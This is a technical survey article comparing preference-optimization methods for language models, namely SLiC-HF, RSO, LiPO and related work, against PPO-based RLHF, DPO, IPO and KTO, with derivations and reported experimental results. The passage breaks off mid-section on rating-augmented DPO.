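# Rishabh Joshi's preference-optimization papers compared with PPO-based RLHF, DPO, IPO and KTO

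## The shared objective and the loss functions

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Usually a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that raters pick. Developers apply it to models that can already follow instructions, mostly to improve qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as a fitting tone or the usefulness of a summary. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose classic form uses the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Since 2023 researchers have proposed simpler substitutes, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

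Rishabh Joshi co-wrote five Google DeepMind papers on preference optimization in 2023 and 2024. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) replaces reinforcement learning with a loss that ranks one response above another. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2023) introduces RSO, which changes which responses the model trains on. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) uses ranked lists of responses instead of pairs. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) introduces DRO, which needs only one response and one score per prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) keeps DPO unchanged but modifies the reward model that labels its data, to make the labels less sensitive to features like length or bold type.

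Joshi is not the first author of any of the five papers. He is second on SLiC-HF, third on RSO, sixth on LiPO and RRM, and one of 18 authors on DRO. Tianqi Liu is an author on all five and first author on RSO, LiPO (jointly with Zhen Qin) and RRM. The ideas are therefore best credited to the teams rather than to Joshi alone.

### RLHF with PPO

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. The first is to fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It starts as the SFT model, and a frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

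Next, raters compare pairs of responses, and the team trains a reward model $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which only the difference between two scores counts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The team fits the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes that every response has a place on a single scale, so it cannot represent people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

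In the last step, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to raise the score. A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages movement away from the reference policy. The cycle then repeats with new responses. This is online training, because the responses come from the policy as it changes. Offline training uses responses fixed in advance.

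Zhao and colleagues objected to the memory, time and effort that last step requires. PPO needs the reward model and a value network, which estimates how much reward to expect, and each may be about as large as the policy. Engineers keep both in memory for speed, so the policy has to be smaller on given hardware. Generating new responses inside the training loop makes every step much slower. Tuning the process takes, in their words, "niche expertise", and they did not attempt it themselves. For their comparison with PPO, they used summaries that another team's PPO model had already generated.

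### From the objective to DPO

PPO is only one way to pursue the goal of that third step. The goal is to find the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big]$$

This problem has an exact solution, the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

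The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the better one has a probability of 73%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it has more than 99.99%, and as $\beta$ grows very large, the split approaches 50:50.

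Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. DPO gets round the obstacle with some algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first logarithm is the log-ratio, which measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference policy. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards, and in that difference the term cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, what remains is

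$$z = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(z)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), train the policy to minimise $-\log\sigma(z)$ over a fixed set of human comparisons. There is no separate reward model, and the policy writes nothing during training. In place of a reward model's score, DPO has $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which its inventors call the implicit reward.

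The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a real network cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small counterexample with one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single parameter. The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but for some mixes of pairs DPO favours the second-best response. A large language model is far less constrained, but the example shows that the result can depend on how often each pair occurs in the data, which one would not expect from the derivation above.

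### The SLiC-HF loss and RSO's reading of it

SLiC-HF appeared in the same month as DPO, May 2023, and came from a different direction. Joshi had co-written an earlier paper on sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which trained a model to give higher probability to outputs that resembled a reference text. Zhao and colleagues put human preference in the place of resemblance. Their loss for one pair is

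$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}|x)$$

The first part is a hinge loss. It is zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by a margin $\delta$, which they set to 1, and it grows linearly below that margin. The second part is a cross-entropy term, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to a target text, either the human-written example from the SFT data or the best of the model's own samples. This term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the SFT model in memory. It is less clear how much the term is needed. In the RSO paper, Liu and colleagues dropped it after varying its weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 500 and finding that the share of summaries a separate judge model preferred to the reference text stayed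 between 67.3% and 67.8%.

Liu and colleagues also explained how SLiC and DPO are related. Both can be read as training a classifier to predict which of two responses wins. DPO fits the classifier by logistic regression on $z$. SLiC is almost a support vector machine, which uses a hinge loss, except that SLiC adds the cross-entropy term and ranks the sampled responses by a tournament. SLiC's classifier also takes raw log-probabilities as input, whereas DPO's takes log-ratios. Suppose the SFT model already gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45. The gap of 5 exceeds the margin, so the SLiC-HF hinge loss is zero from the start and the policy learns nothing from ranking the pair. With log-ratios, every pair starts at $z = 0$, and the policy has to move relative to the reference policy before the loss falls. Liu and colleagues replaced SLiC's log-probabilities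 with log-ratios and called the resulting loss hinge-norm. They called DPO's loss sigmoid-norm.

### Three losses in one form

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extended this reading to a family of losses. Any convex function $f$ that slopes downwards at zero gives a usable loss $f(z)$, and DPO, normalised SLiC and IPO differ only in the choice of $f$.

| Method | $f(z)$ | Loss at $z=0.5$ | Loss at $z=3$ | Effect of further training at $z=3$ |
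|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.47 | 0.05 | widens the gap slightly |
| SLiC, normalised | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 0.50 | 0 | none |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 0.25 | 4 | narrows the gap |

At $z = 0.5$ the policy leans slightly in the right direction, and all three losses push $z$ upwards. At $z = 3$ their effects differ. DPO's loss is small but still falling, so it keeps pushing $z$ up, though ever more weakly. The hinge loss stops pushing at $z = 1$. IPO's loss is lowest at $z = 1$ and rises on both sides, so it pulls the policy back. In its original form, which *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reproduces, IPO squares the difference of log-ratios minus $1/(2\beta)$. That is the same loss up to a constant factor and a doubling of $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ taken from one paper may need converting before it is used with another paper's formula.

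None of the three formulas contains an explicit KL penalty, but Tang and colleagues identified a term that helps hold the policy near the reference policy. They approximated the loss around $z = 0$, where training begins. There a smooth $f$ splits into a term that widens the gap between the two responses' log-ratios and a term that penalises the square of that gap. For a given $\beta$, the squared term is half as strong in DPO as in IPO, relative to the first term. It covers only the responses in the training set, whereas a true KL penalty covers whatever the policy itself is likely to write. In their summarisation runs, the squared term and the KL divergence moved together while the policy was close to the reference policy, but stopped doing so as it drifted.

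DPO's loss always rewards a wider gap in implicit rewards, which matters most when the labels never conflict. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite reward gap. In *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) showed that DPO's implicit reward gap goes to infinity at every global minimum of the loss if no response occurs in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. This holds for any value of $\beta$, though a larger $\beta$ slows the gap's growth.

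The gap can be infinite without the preferred response becoming likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +15 for the preferred response and −15 for the rejected one give $z = 3$. Log-ratios of −5 and −35 give the same $z$ and the same loss, although the policy now writes the preferred response about 150 times less often than the reference policy did. The missing probability goes to responses outside the training data. Fisch and colleagues showed that, for a toy policy that ignores word order, it can go to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. Lambert describes a milder version as common in real DPO runs, where both responses become less likely but the rejected one's probability falls further, and adds that the practical effect is not well known. The hinge loss and IPO keep the gap finite, but they also depend only on the difference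 between the log-ratios, so they do not prevent both probabilities from falling.

Papers differ on how close real training comes to the limit. Fisch and colleagues argue that their conditions are more realistic than they look, since most datasets have one label per pair and the policy has billions of parameters. RSO's main runs fit the first condition closely, because each sampled response enters exactly one pair. Tang and colleagues point out that human preferences are almost never unanimous, and that DPO behaves reasonably well when they are not. Teams also stop training early. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best against the reference texts rather than the one with the lowest loss.

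### How much the choice of loss matters

Although the losses behave very differently at large $z$, they mostly produce similar models. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation policies with six losses across a wide range of $\beta$ and scored the checkpoints with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they treated as the ground truth. For every loss, the score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy, and the peak scores were similar. The peak occurred at a $\beta$ of around 1 for the squared loss and closer to 10 for most of the others. A comparison at a single fixed $\beta$ can therefore make one loss look better only because that $\beta$ is closer to its best value.

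A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tests 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and finds none significantly better than plain DPO. With five runs and a strict threshold for significance, the test would miss a small gain, but it should have detected a large one. The paper estimates that the loss function makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with roughly fifty for model size.

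RSO's own experiments allow the comparison on identical data. Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering as a helpful assistant (AnthropicHH). An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer, labelled the training pairs. The proxy win rate is how often that same ranking model prefers the policy's response to the reference text. The judge win rate is the same measure with a separate language model, PaLM 2-L, as the judge. These are the results for the three losses on RSO's training pairs:

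| Loss | TL;DR, proxy | TL;DR, judge | AnthropicHH, proxy | AnthropicHH, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid-norm (DPO's loss) | 92.37% | 71.86% | 86.94% | 40.98% |
| Hinge-norm | 92.80% | 70.84% | 84.44% | 38.58% |
| Plain hinge (SLiC) | 93.36% | 69.26% | 82.21% | 32.56% |

When both losses use log-ratios, the judge win rates for logistic and hinge differ by 1.0 point on summaries and 2.4 on dialogue. Leaving out the reference policy lowers the win rate more on dialogue, where the plain hinge loss is 6 points behind hinge-norm. On summaries, plain hinge has the highest proxy win rate of the three losses but the lowest judge win rate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the ranking model's score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

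Human ratings of the two normalised losses were also inconclusive. On a scale of 1 to 5, raters gave the sigmoid-norm summaries an average of 4.02 and the hinge-norm summaries 3.97. On dialogue the averages were 3.37 and 3.60, the reverse of the judge model's order, though the raters never saw outputs from the two losses side by side.

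## Where the training responses come from

A loss function determines what the policy learns from a pair of responses, but not which pairs it trains on. DPO's derivation leaves that choice open, because its formula for the preference probability holds for any two responses to a prompt. With limited data the choice matters, since the policy gets reliable guidance only about the kinds of response that appear in the pairs. In the RSO paper, Liu and colleagues argue that the best pairs for estimating the optimal policy would be samples from the optimal policy itself, which nobody has before training. They compare three substitutes:

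- Other models' responses, with people choosing the better one. DPO normally uses such data, and Liu and colleagues call this source "direct".
- The SFT model's own responses, with a ranking model choosing the better one. The main variant of SLiC-HF works this way.
- Responses from an estimate of the optimal policy, again with a ranking model choosing. This is RSO.

All three are offline, because the responses are fixed before training begins.

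### SLiC-HF and the comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues had already tried both direct data and SFT samples on Reddit TL;DR. Their direct variant trained on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from several other models. For the sample-and-rank variant, the SFT model generated eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament. Each of the tournament's seven matches supplied one training pair.

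The direct variant's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer, while sample-and-rank converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the direct variant had trouble because it trained on text unlike what its own model would write. They still got a proxy win rate of 82.9% from it by stopping at a good checkpoint, against 86.2% for sample-and-rank. That measure favours sample-and-rank, because the ranking model that scored the summaries had also labelled its training pairs. When a reward model that scores one summary at a time supplied the labels instead, sample-and-rank reached 82.4%, no better than the direct variant.

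Human raters preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%. The test was uncontrolled because the PPO summaries came from another team's earlier work. The two systems had different architectures, and SLiC-HF's ranking model was nearly twice the size of the PPO model's reward model. SLiC-HF's summaries were slightly longer, and at similar lengths the two systems did about equally well. When a reward model that scores one summary at a time replaced the ranking model as labeller, SLiC-HF's lead shrank to 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. Raters split by the same 56% to 44% between the two teams' SFT models, which had no preference training. The evidence supports the claim that SLiC-HF can match an existing PPO model with a much smaller policy, but not that it would beat PPO under equal conditions.

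SLiC-HF and the PPO run both sampled roughly a million summaries, so SLiC-HF's savings don't come from generating less text. SLiC-HF's summaries all came from one frozen model, which let the team generate them in parallel before training, whereas the PPO run had to update its policy after every batch of 512.

### RSO's rejection sampling

Sampling from the SFT model gives responses typical of the policy before training. RSO tries to find responses typical of the policy after training. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. One can therefore let the SFT model write responses and keep each with a probability proportional to that factor. Dividing by the largest factor keeps every probability at or below 1, and the intractable sum $Z(x)$ cancels:

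$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

This is statistical rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. To compute the rewards, the ranking model compares each candidate with a randomly chosen SFT response. The candidate's reward is its log-odds of winning, obtained by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula.

For each prompt, the SFT model generates 64 responses. The algorithm goes through them and accepts each with the probability above. After each pass, it removes the accepted responses and recalculates $r_{\max}$. The best remaining response always has an acceptance probability of 1, so each pass accepts at least one. The algorithm stops once it has accepted eight responses, which form four pairs for the ranking model to label.

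The value of $\beta$ controls how selective the procedure is. For three candidates with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the acceptance probabilities on the first pass are:

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.135 | 0.82 |
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.018 | 0.67 |

With $\beta$ near zero, RSO accepts only the highest-scoring response in each pass. Keeping one response is then the same as best-of-N sampling, and keeping eight gives the top eight of 64. This setting relies entirely on the ranking model's scores, including its mistakes. With a very large $\beta$, RSO accepts every response, which makes it ordinary sampling from the SFT model. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summaries, and 0.5 gave the highest proxy win rate.

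RSO's implementation follows its statistical derivation only loosely. The derivation uses a single $\beta$, but Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5 for sampling and 0.05 in the loss. The accepted responses therefore approximate a policy closer to the SFT model than the one implied by the loss. They are also guaranteed to follow the intended distribution only if the number of candidates is unlimited. With 64 candidates, RSO can only choose among responses that the SFT model already writes fairly often. A response that the SFT model produces once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of being among the 64.

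### What the three sources achieved

The table shows results for a 770-million-parameter policy trained with DPO's loss. The judge columns give win rates, and the rater columns show how often people picked each source's response when they saw all three side by side. Some comparisons had no winner, so these shares don't add up to 100%.

| Source of pairs | TL;DR, judge | TL;DR, raters | AnthropicHH, judge | AnthropicHH, raters |
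|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.72% | 21% | 24.01% | 15% |
| SFT samples | 69.02% | 10% | 39.56% | 22% |
| RSO samples | 71.86% | 48% | 40.98% | 31% |

RSO ranks first in every column with both the judge and the raters, but its advantage over plain SFT samples is less consistent. On AnthropicHH, the judge win rate rises by 17 points in total, and 15.6 of those come from switching from direct data to SFT samples, before any rejection sampling. That switch also replaces human labels with the ranking model's. No experiment has people label the SFT samples or the ranking model relabel the responses in the direct data, so the effect of the new responses can't be separated from the effect of the new labels.

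On TL;DR, the raters preferred the model trained on direct data to the one trained on SFT samples, while the judge ranked them the other way round. The models trained on SFT samples and RSO samples may write similar summaries, so that a slightly better RSO summary takes the vote each time. That would explain at most part of the reversal, because the raters also scored each summary separately and gave the direct model an average of 3.84 out of 5 and the SFT-sample model 3.74. The same reversal appeared with the hinge-norm loss. For summaries, then, the human evidence favours RSO but doesn't support the idea that a model's own samples are better than other models' responses.

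Liu and colleagues also tested whether the selection step is needed. They trained on all 64 SFT samples, using a full tournament to form the pairs, and got a judge win rate of 71.1% on TL;DR, less than a point below RSO. The tournament puts high-scoring responses in more pairs, so it has some of the same effect as rejection sampling, but it produces 63 pairs per prompt where RSO needs four. RSO's main benefit here may be that it achieves about the same quality with far fewer pairs. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time.

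With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the three sources ranked in the same order. Their judge win rates were nearly equal on TL;DR, at 85.0%, 85.7% and 86.0%. On AnthropicHH they were 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3%, so the source of the pairs still mattered a great deal for dialogue. The paper has no PPO baseline, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their lack of expertise with RLHF.

### Refreshing the responses during training

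RSO samples its responses from a single estimate of the final policy. Online training needs no such estimate, because it samples from the policy as it changes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts from real users. A copy of the model wrote several responses to each prompt, a fixed reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a DPO pair. They varied how often they updated the copy to match the model being trained.

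They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The outcome measure is AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline model, here with a correction for length:

| Method | Copy updated | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4o judge |
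|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | every step | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | every step | 75.2% | 55.0% |

The gap between offline and online DPO is far larger than any difference between the losses in the previous section. Updating every 10 steps worked almost as well as updating at every step, so most of the benefit doesn't require fully online training. GRPO did slightly worse than online DPO on this benchmark, but the two were closer on Arena-Hard.

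Online training also did better in the team's mathematics experiments, where a program checked the answers instead of a learned reward model. On the Math500 test, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%. Updating the copy every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, updating it every step to 58.7%, and GRPO to 58.1%. The online advantage is smaller than on AlpacaEval but still clear, which makes it less likely that the online models gained only by exploiting a reward model with preferences similar to the judge's.

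The likely reason is that offline pairs go out of date. As the policy changes during training, it starts to generate responses unlike any in the dataset, and the loss can keep falling while those responses get worse. DPO can move probability to such responses, as the previous section described. Online sampling includes them in the next batch, where the reward model can give them low scores.

This suggests that selecting better responses at the start, as RSO does, recovers only part of the available improvement. The offline arm of this experiment closely resembles RSO's SFT-sample baseline, since both sample once from the starting model and label the responses with a learned model. Lanchantin and colleagues describe RSO as closer to online DPO than the offline arm is, but not fully online. They did not test RSO, so it is unknown how much of the 30-point gap between offline and online DPO it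 would close. Liu and colleagues note that one could repeat RSO for several rounds, each starting from the latest policy. The good results from occasional updates make this look worthwhile.

### Joshi's work on online and iterative training

Joshi co-wrote two papers that move in this direction, both from 2024. The first, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues), introduces online IPO. It keeps IPO's loss but samples both responses from the current policy, and a trained preference model estimates the probability $p$ that people would prefer the first to the second. The policy trains on both orderings of the pair, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, which avoids treating a single label as certain. With these weights and $p = 0.8$, for example, even DPO's loss would be lowest at a finite gap of $z = 1.39$.

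Switching from offline to online data also changes IPO's objective. Offline IPO trains a policy to produce responses that people prefer to those in the dataset. Online IPO compares the policy's responses with each other, and Calandriello and colleagues prove that its solution is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each is rewarded for being preferred and subject to a KL penalty. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the dataset consists mostly of A. Offline IPO will favour C, because C beats A. Under online IPO, once C becomes common, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability, the equilibrium is one third each.

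In their experiment, 770-million-parameter models summarised news articles, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO 61% of the time, and beat an online version of normalised SLiC equally often. The choice of loss therefore made more difference here than in most of the offline comparisons, though on only one task and with small models. Online IPO also beat a basic reinforcement-learning method 79% of the time. That baseline was not PPO, and it was at a disadvantage because the team fixed its checkpoint early and then chose the other methods' checkpoints by how well they did against it.

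The second paper, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), applies repeated rounds of training to models that solve math problems over as many as six turns, writing Python code and reading its output. In each round, the model wrote 20 solutions per problem, and the previous round's model wrote another 10 for variety. The researchers checked the final answers and made each pair from one correct and one incorrect solution. The loss excludes the Python interpreter's output because the model did not write it.

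After one round, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 81.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.1% to 49.1% on the harder MATH test. The full procedure raised these scores to 83.9% and 51.2%. A simpler version, which treats the whole exchange as one response, worked about as well with KTO as with DPO.

Fresh responses do not explain all of this gain. Xiong and colleagues also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, so the KL penalty limited each round's change rather than the total. When they kept the original reference policy throughout, the scores were only 79.9% and 48.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the response-writing copy in some of their runs, which may complicate their results in the same way. Part of the apparent benefit of newer data could come from a looser constraint.

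### The case for offline data

Online training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes does already. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that outside responses can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet produce reliably, while its own responses are better for correcting it in the situations it reaches. They also distinguish who wrote the responses from when they were collected. RSO trains offline on responses written entirely by the starting model, so it gets neither new behaviour from outside nor responses from the model as it changes during training.

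Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* how valuable good outside responses can be. They sorted responses to the same prompts into five quality levels and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different combinations. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. The score varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they instead kept the best response as the preferred one and changed the quality of the rejected one.

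Making 10% of the data on-policy, by using the model's own responses as rejected examples, raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% gave no further gain. A developer with excellent responses from a stronger model may therefore do better to train on them than to replace them with the policy's own.

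Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred response matters most and that the rejected one often matters little. This seems to depend on the preferred responses coming from a better source than the rejected ones. In the SLiC-HF experiments, both responses came from the same SFT model. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on only the best of eight samples, the proxy win rate was 65.4%, about 21 points below what they got by ranking better samples above worse ones.

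Offline data can also save money and time, especially when each response is expensive to generate. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. In a trial with GRPO, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead fine-tuned the model on 33,000 recorded searches, then applied DPO to 21,000 pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model. Collecting this data also required live searches, but other teams can reuse it without repeating them.

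OffSeeker, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with DPO, scored 26.6 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained partly online scored 25.5, and WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of OffSeeker's size, scored 31.8. OffSeeker and WebExplorer each scored higher than the other on three of six benchmarks. Because these agents learned from different data, before-and-after scores for a single agent are more informative. On the same Chinese test, DPO raised OffSeeker's score from 24.2 to 26.6. Reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, but lowered that of the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive from 15.7 to 15.1.

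## Pairs, lists and single scores as feedback

A pairwise label records which of two responses won, but not by how much, or whether both were good or both were poor. Raters and reward models can often supply more information. Someone who has read a long prompt can rank several responses to it with little extra effort, and a ranking model gives the probability that one response beats another. Chatbot users may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. LiPO trains on scored lists of responses, and DRO trains on one scored response at a time.

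### Ranked lists

In the LiPO paper, Liu and colleagues use two lists of three responses to show what is lost when a method uses only the order of the responses. The first list has labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and the second has 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Such a method treats the two lists identically, although the first has a clear winner and the second is nearly a three-way tie.

In the main experiments, the SFT model generates eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compares every pair. A response's label is its average probability of winning. Since one response's win is another's loss, the labels in a list average 0.5 regardless of how good the responses are overall.

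The loss comes from learning-to-rank, a field that developed methods for applications such as web search, where mistakes near the top of the results matter most. The version that Liu and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, applies DPO's loss to every pair in the list and gives each pair a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} w_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad w_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

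Here $\psi_i$ is a response's label, $s_i$ is its implicit reward, and $\tau_i$ is its current rank when the list is sorted by implicit reward. The first factor grows with the gap between the labels. The second grows with the distance between the ranks and is larger near the top of the list. If the ranks are the same, the weights for the near-tie above are about 40 to 60 times smaller than those for the list with a clear winner.

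Suppose three responses have labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the policy wrongly ranks the 0.5 response first, the 0.9 response second and the 0.1 response third:

| Pair (labels) | Label factor | Rank factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.369 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.131 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 against 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.500 | 0.171 |

The pair with the widest label gap has the smallest weight because its two responses are ranked next to each other, in second and third place. The pair with the largest weight is already in the right order, but it has that weight because swapping it would damage the ranking most. The policy still learns most from the wrongly ordered pair, because the logistic loss is steeper there. If the implicit rewards are 0.5, 0 and −0.5 from first place to third, the gradient with respect to the reward difference has a size of 0.104 for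 the wrongly ordered pair, compared with 0.046 and 0.039 for the other two.

The main comparison is with DPO trained on all the pairs from the same lists, so it tests the weighting and not just the amount of data. A third method uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. It uses the full order but ignores the size of the label gaps. These are the results for a 770-million-parameter policy, with the rater columns showing how often people chose each method's response from the three:

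| Loss | TL;DR, judge | TL;DR, raters | AnthropicHH, judge | AnthropicHH, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 67.09% | 19% | 44.80% | 20% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.13% | 16% | 43.25% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.26% | 40% | 47.90% | 27% |

LiPO-λ comes first in every column, though its 95% confidence interval for the judge win rate on TL;DR overlaps with DPO's. The raters' preference for LiPO-λ on TL;DR looks much stronger than the judge's, but their separate quality scores were closer, at 3.80 out of 5 for LiPO-λ and 3.63 for DPO. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on TL;DR and 1.0 on AnthropicHH, but the intervals overlapped on both tasks.

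Most of the losses, including DPO's, gave better results when the lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as the lists got longer. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of lists by running DPO on all the pairs, and LiPO-λ adds a smaller gain. Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO, so a loss computed over the whole list isn't necessarily an improvement.

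Liu and colleagues also tried human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset, with three responses per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of the judge's comparisons with the reference text and DPO won 25.5%, a difference of two or three of the 155 test prompts. Rankings don't show how much better one response is than another, so this experiment could not test the main advantage of scored lists.

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the list length, from 28 for eight responses to 120 for 16. SLiC-HF's knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons for eight responses. The ranking model compares the pairs once, before training, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a subset of the comparisons might be enough to estimate the labels.

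### Adding ratings to pairs

A developer can also keep pairs and record how much better the winner was. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why this could help in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the preferred response's reward is higher by 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons. If the gap is 10, it wins about once in 22,000. It takes a great many comparisons to distinguish these two gaps using only wins and losses, but a single accurate rating of each response would be enough. In their theoretical bounds, the amount of data that ranking-only methods need grows exponentially with the range of rewards, while one of their own methods avoids this.

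They propose two main changes to DPO. Write $z$ for DPO's gap in implicit rewards and $g$ for the gap in ratings:

$$\text{RDPO: } -\log\sigma(z - c\,g) \qquad\qquad \text{ML-RDPO: } -\log\sigma(z) + \frac{(g-z)^2}{2v}$$

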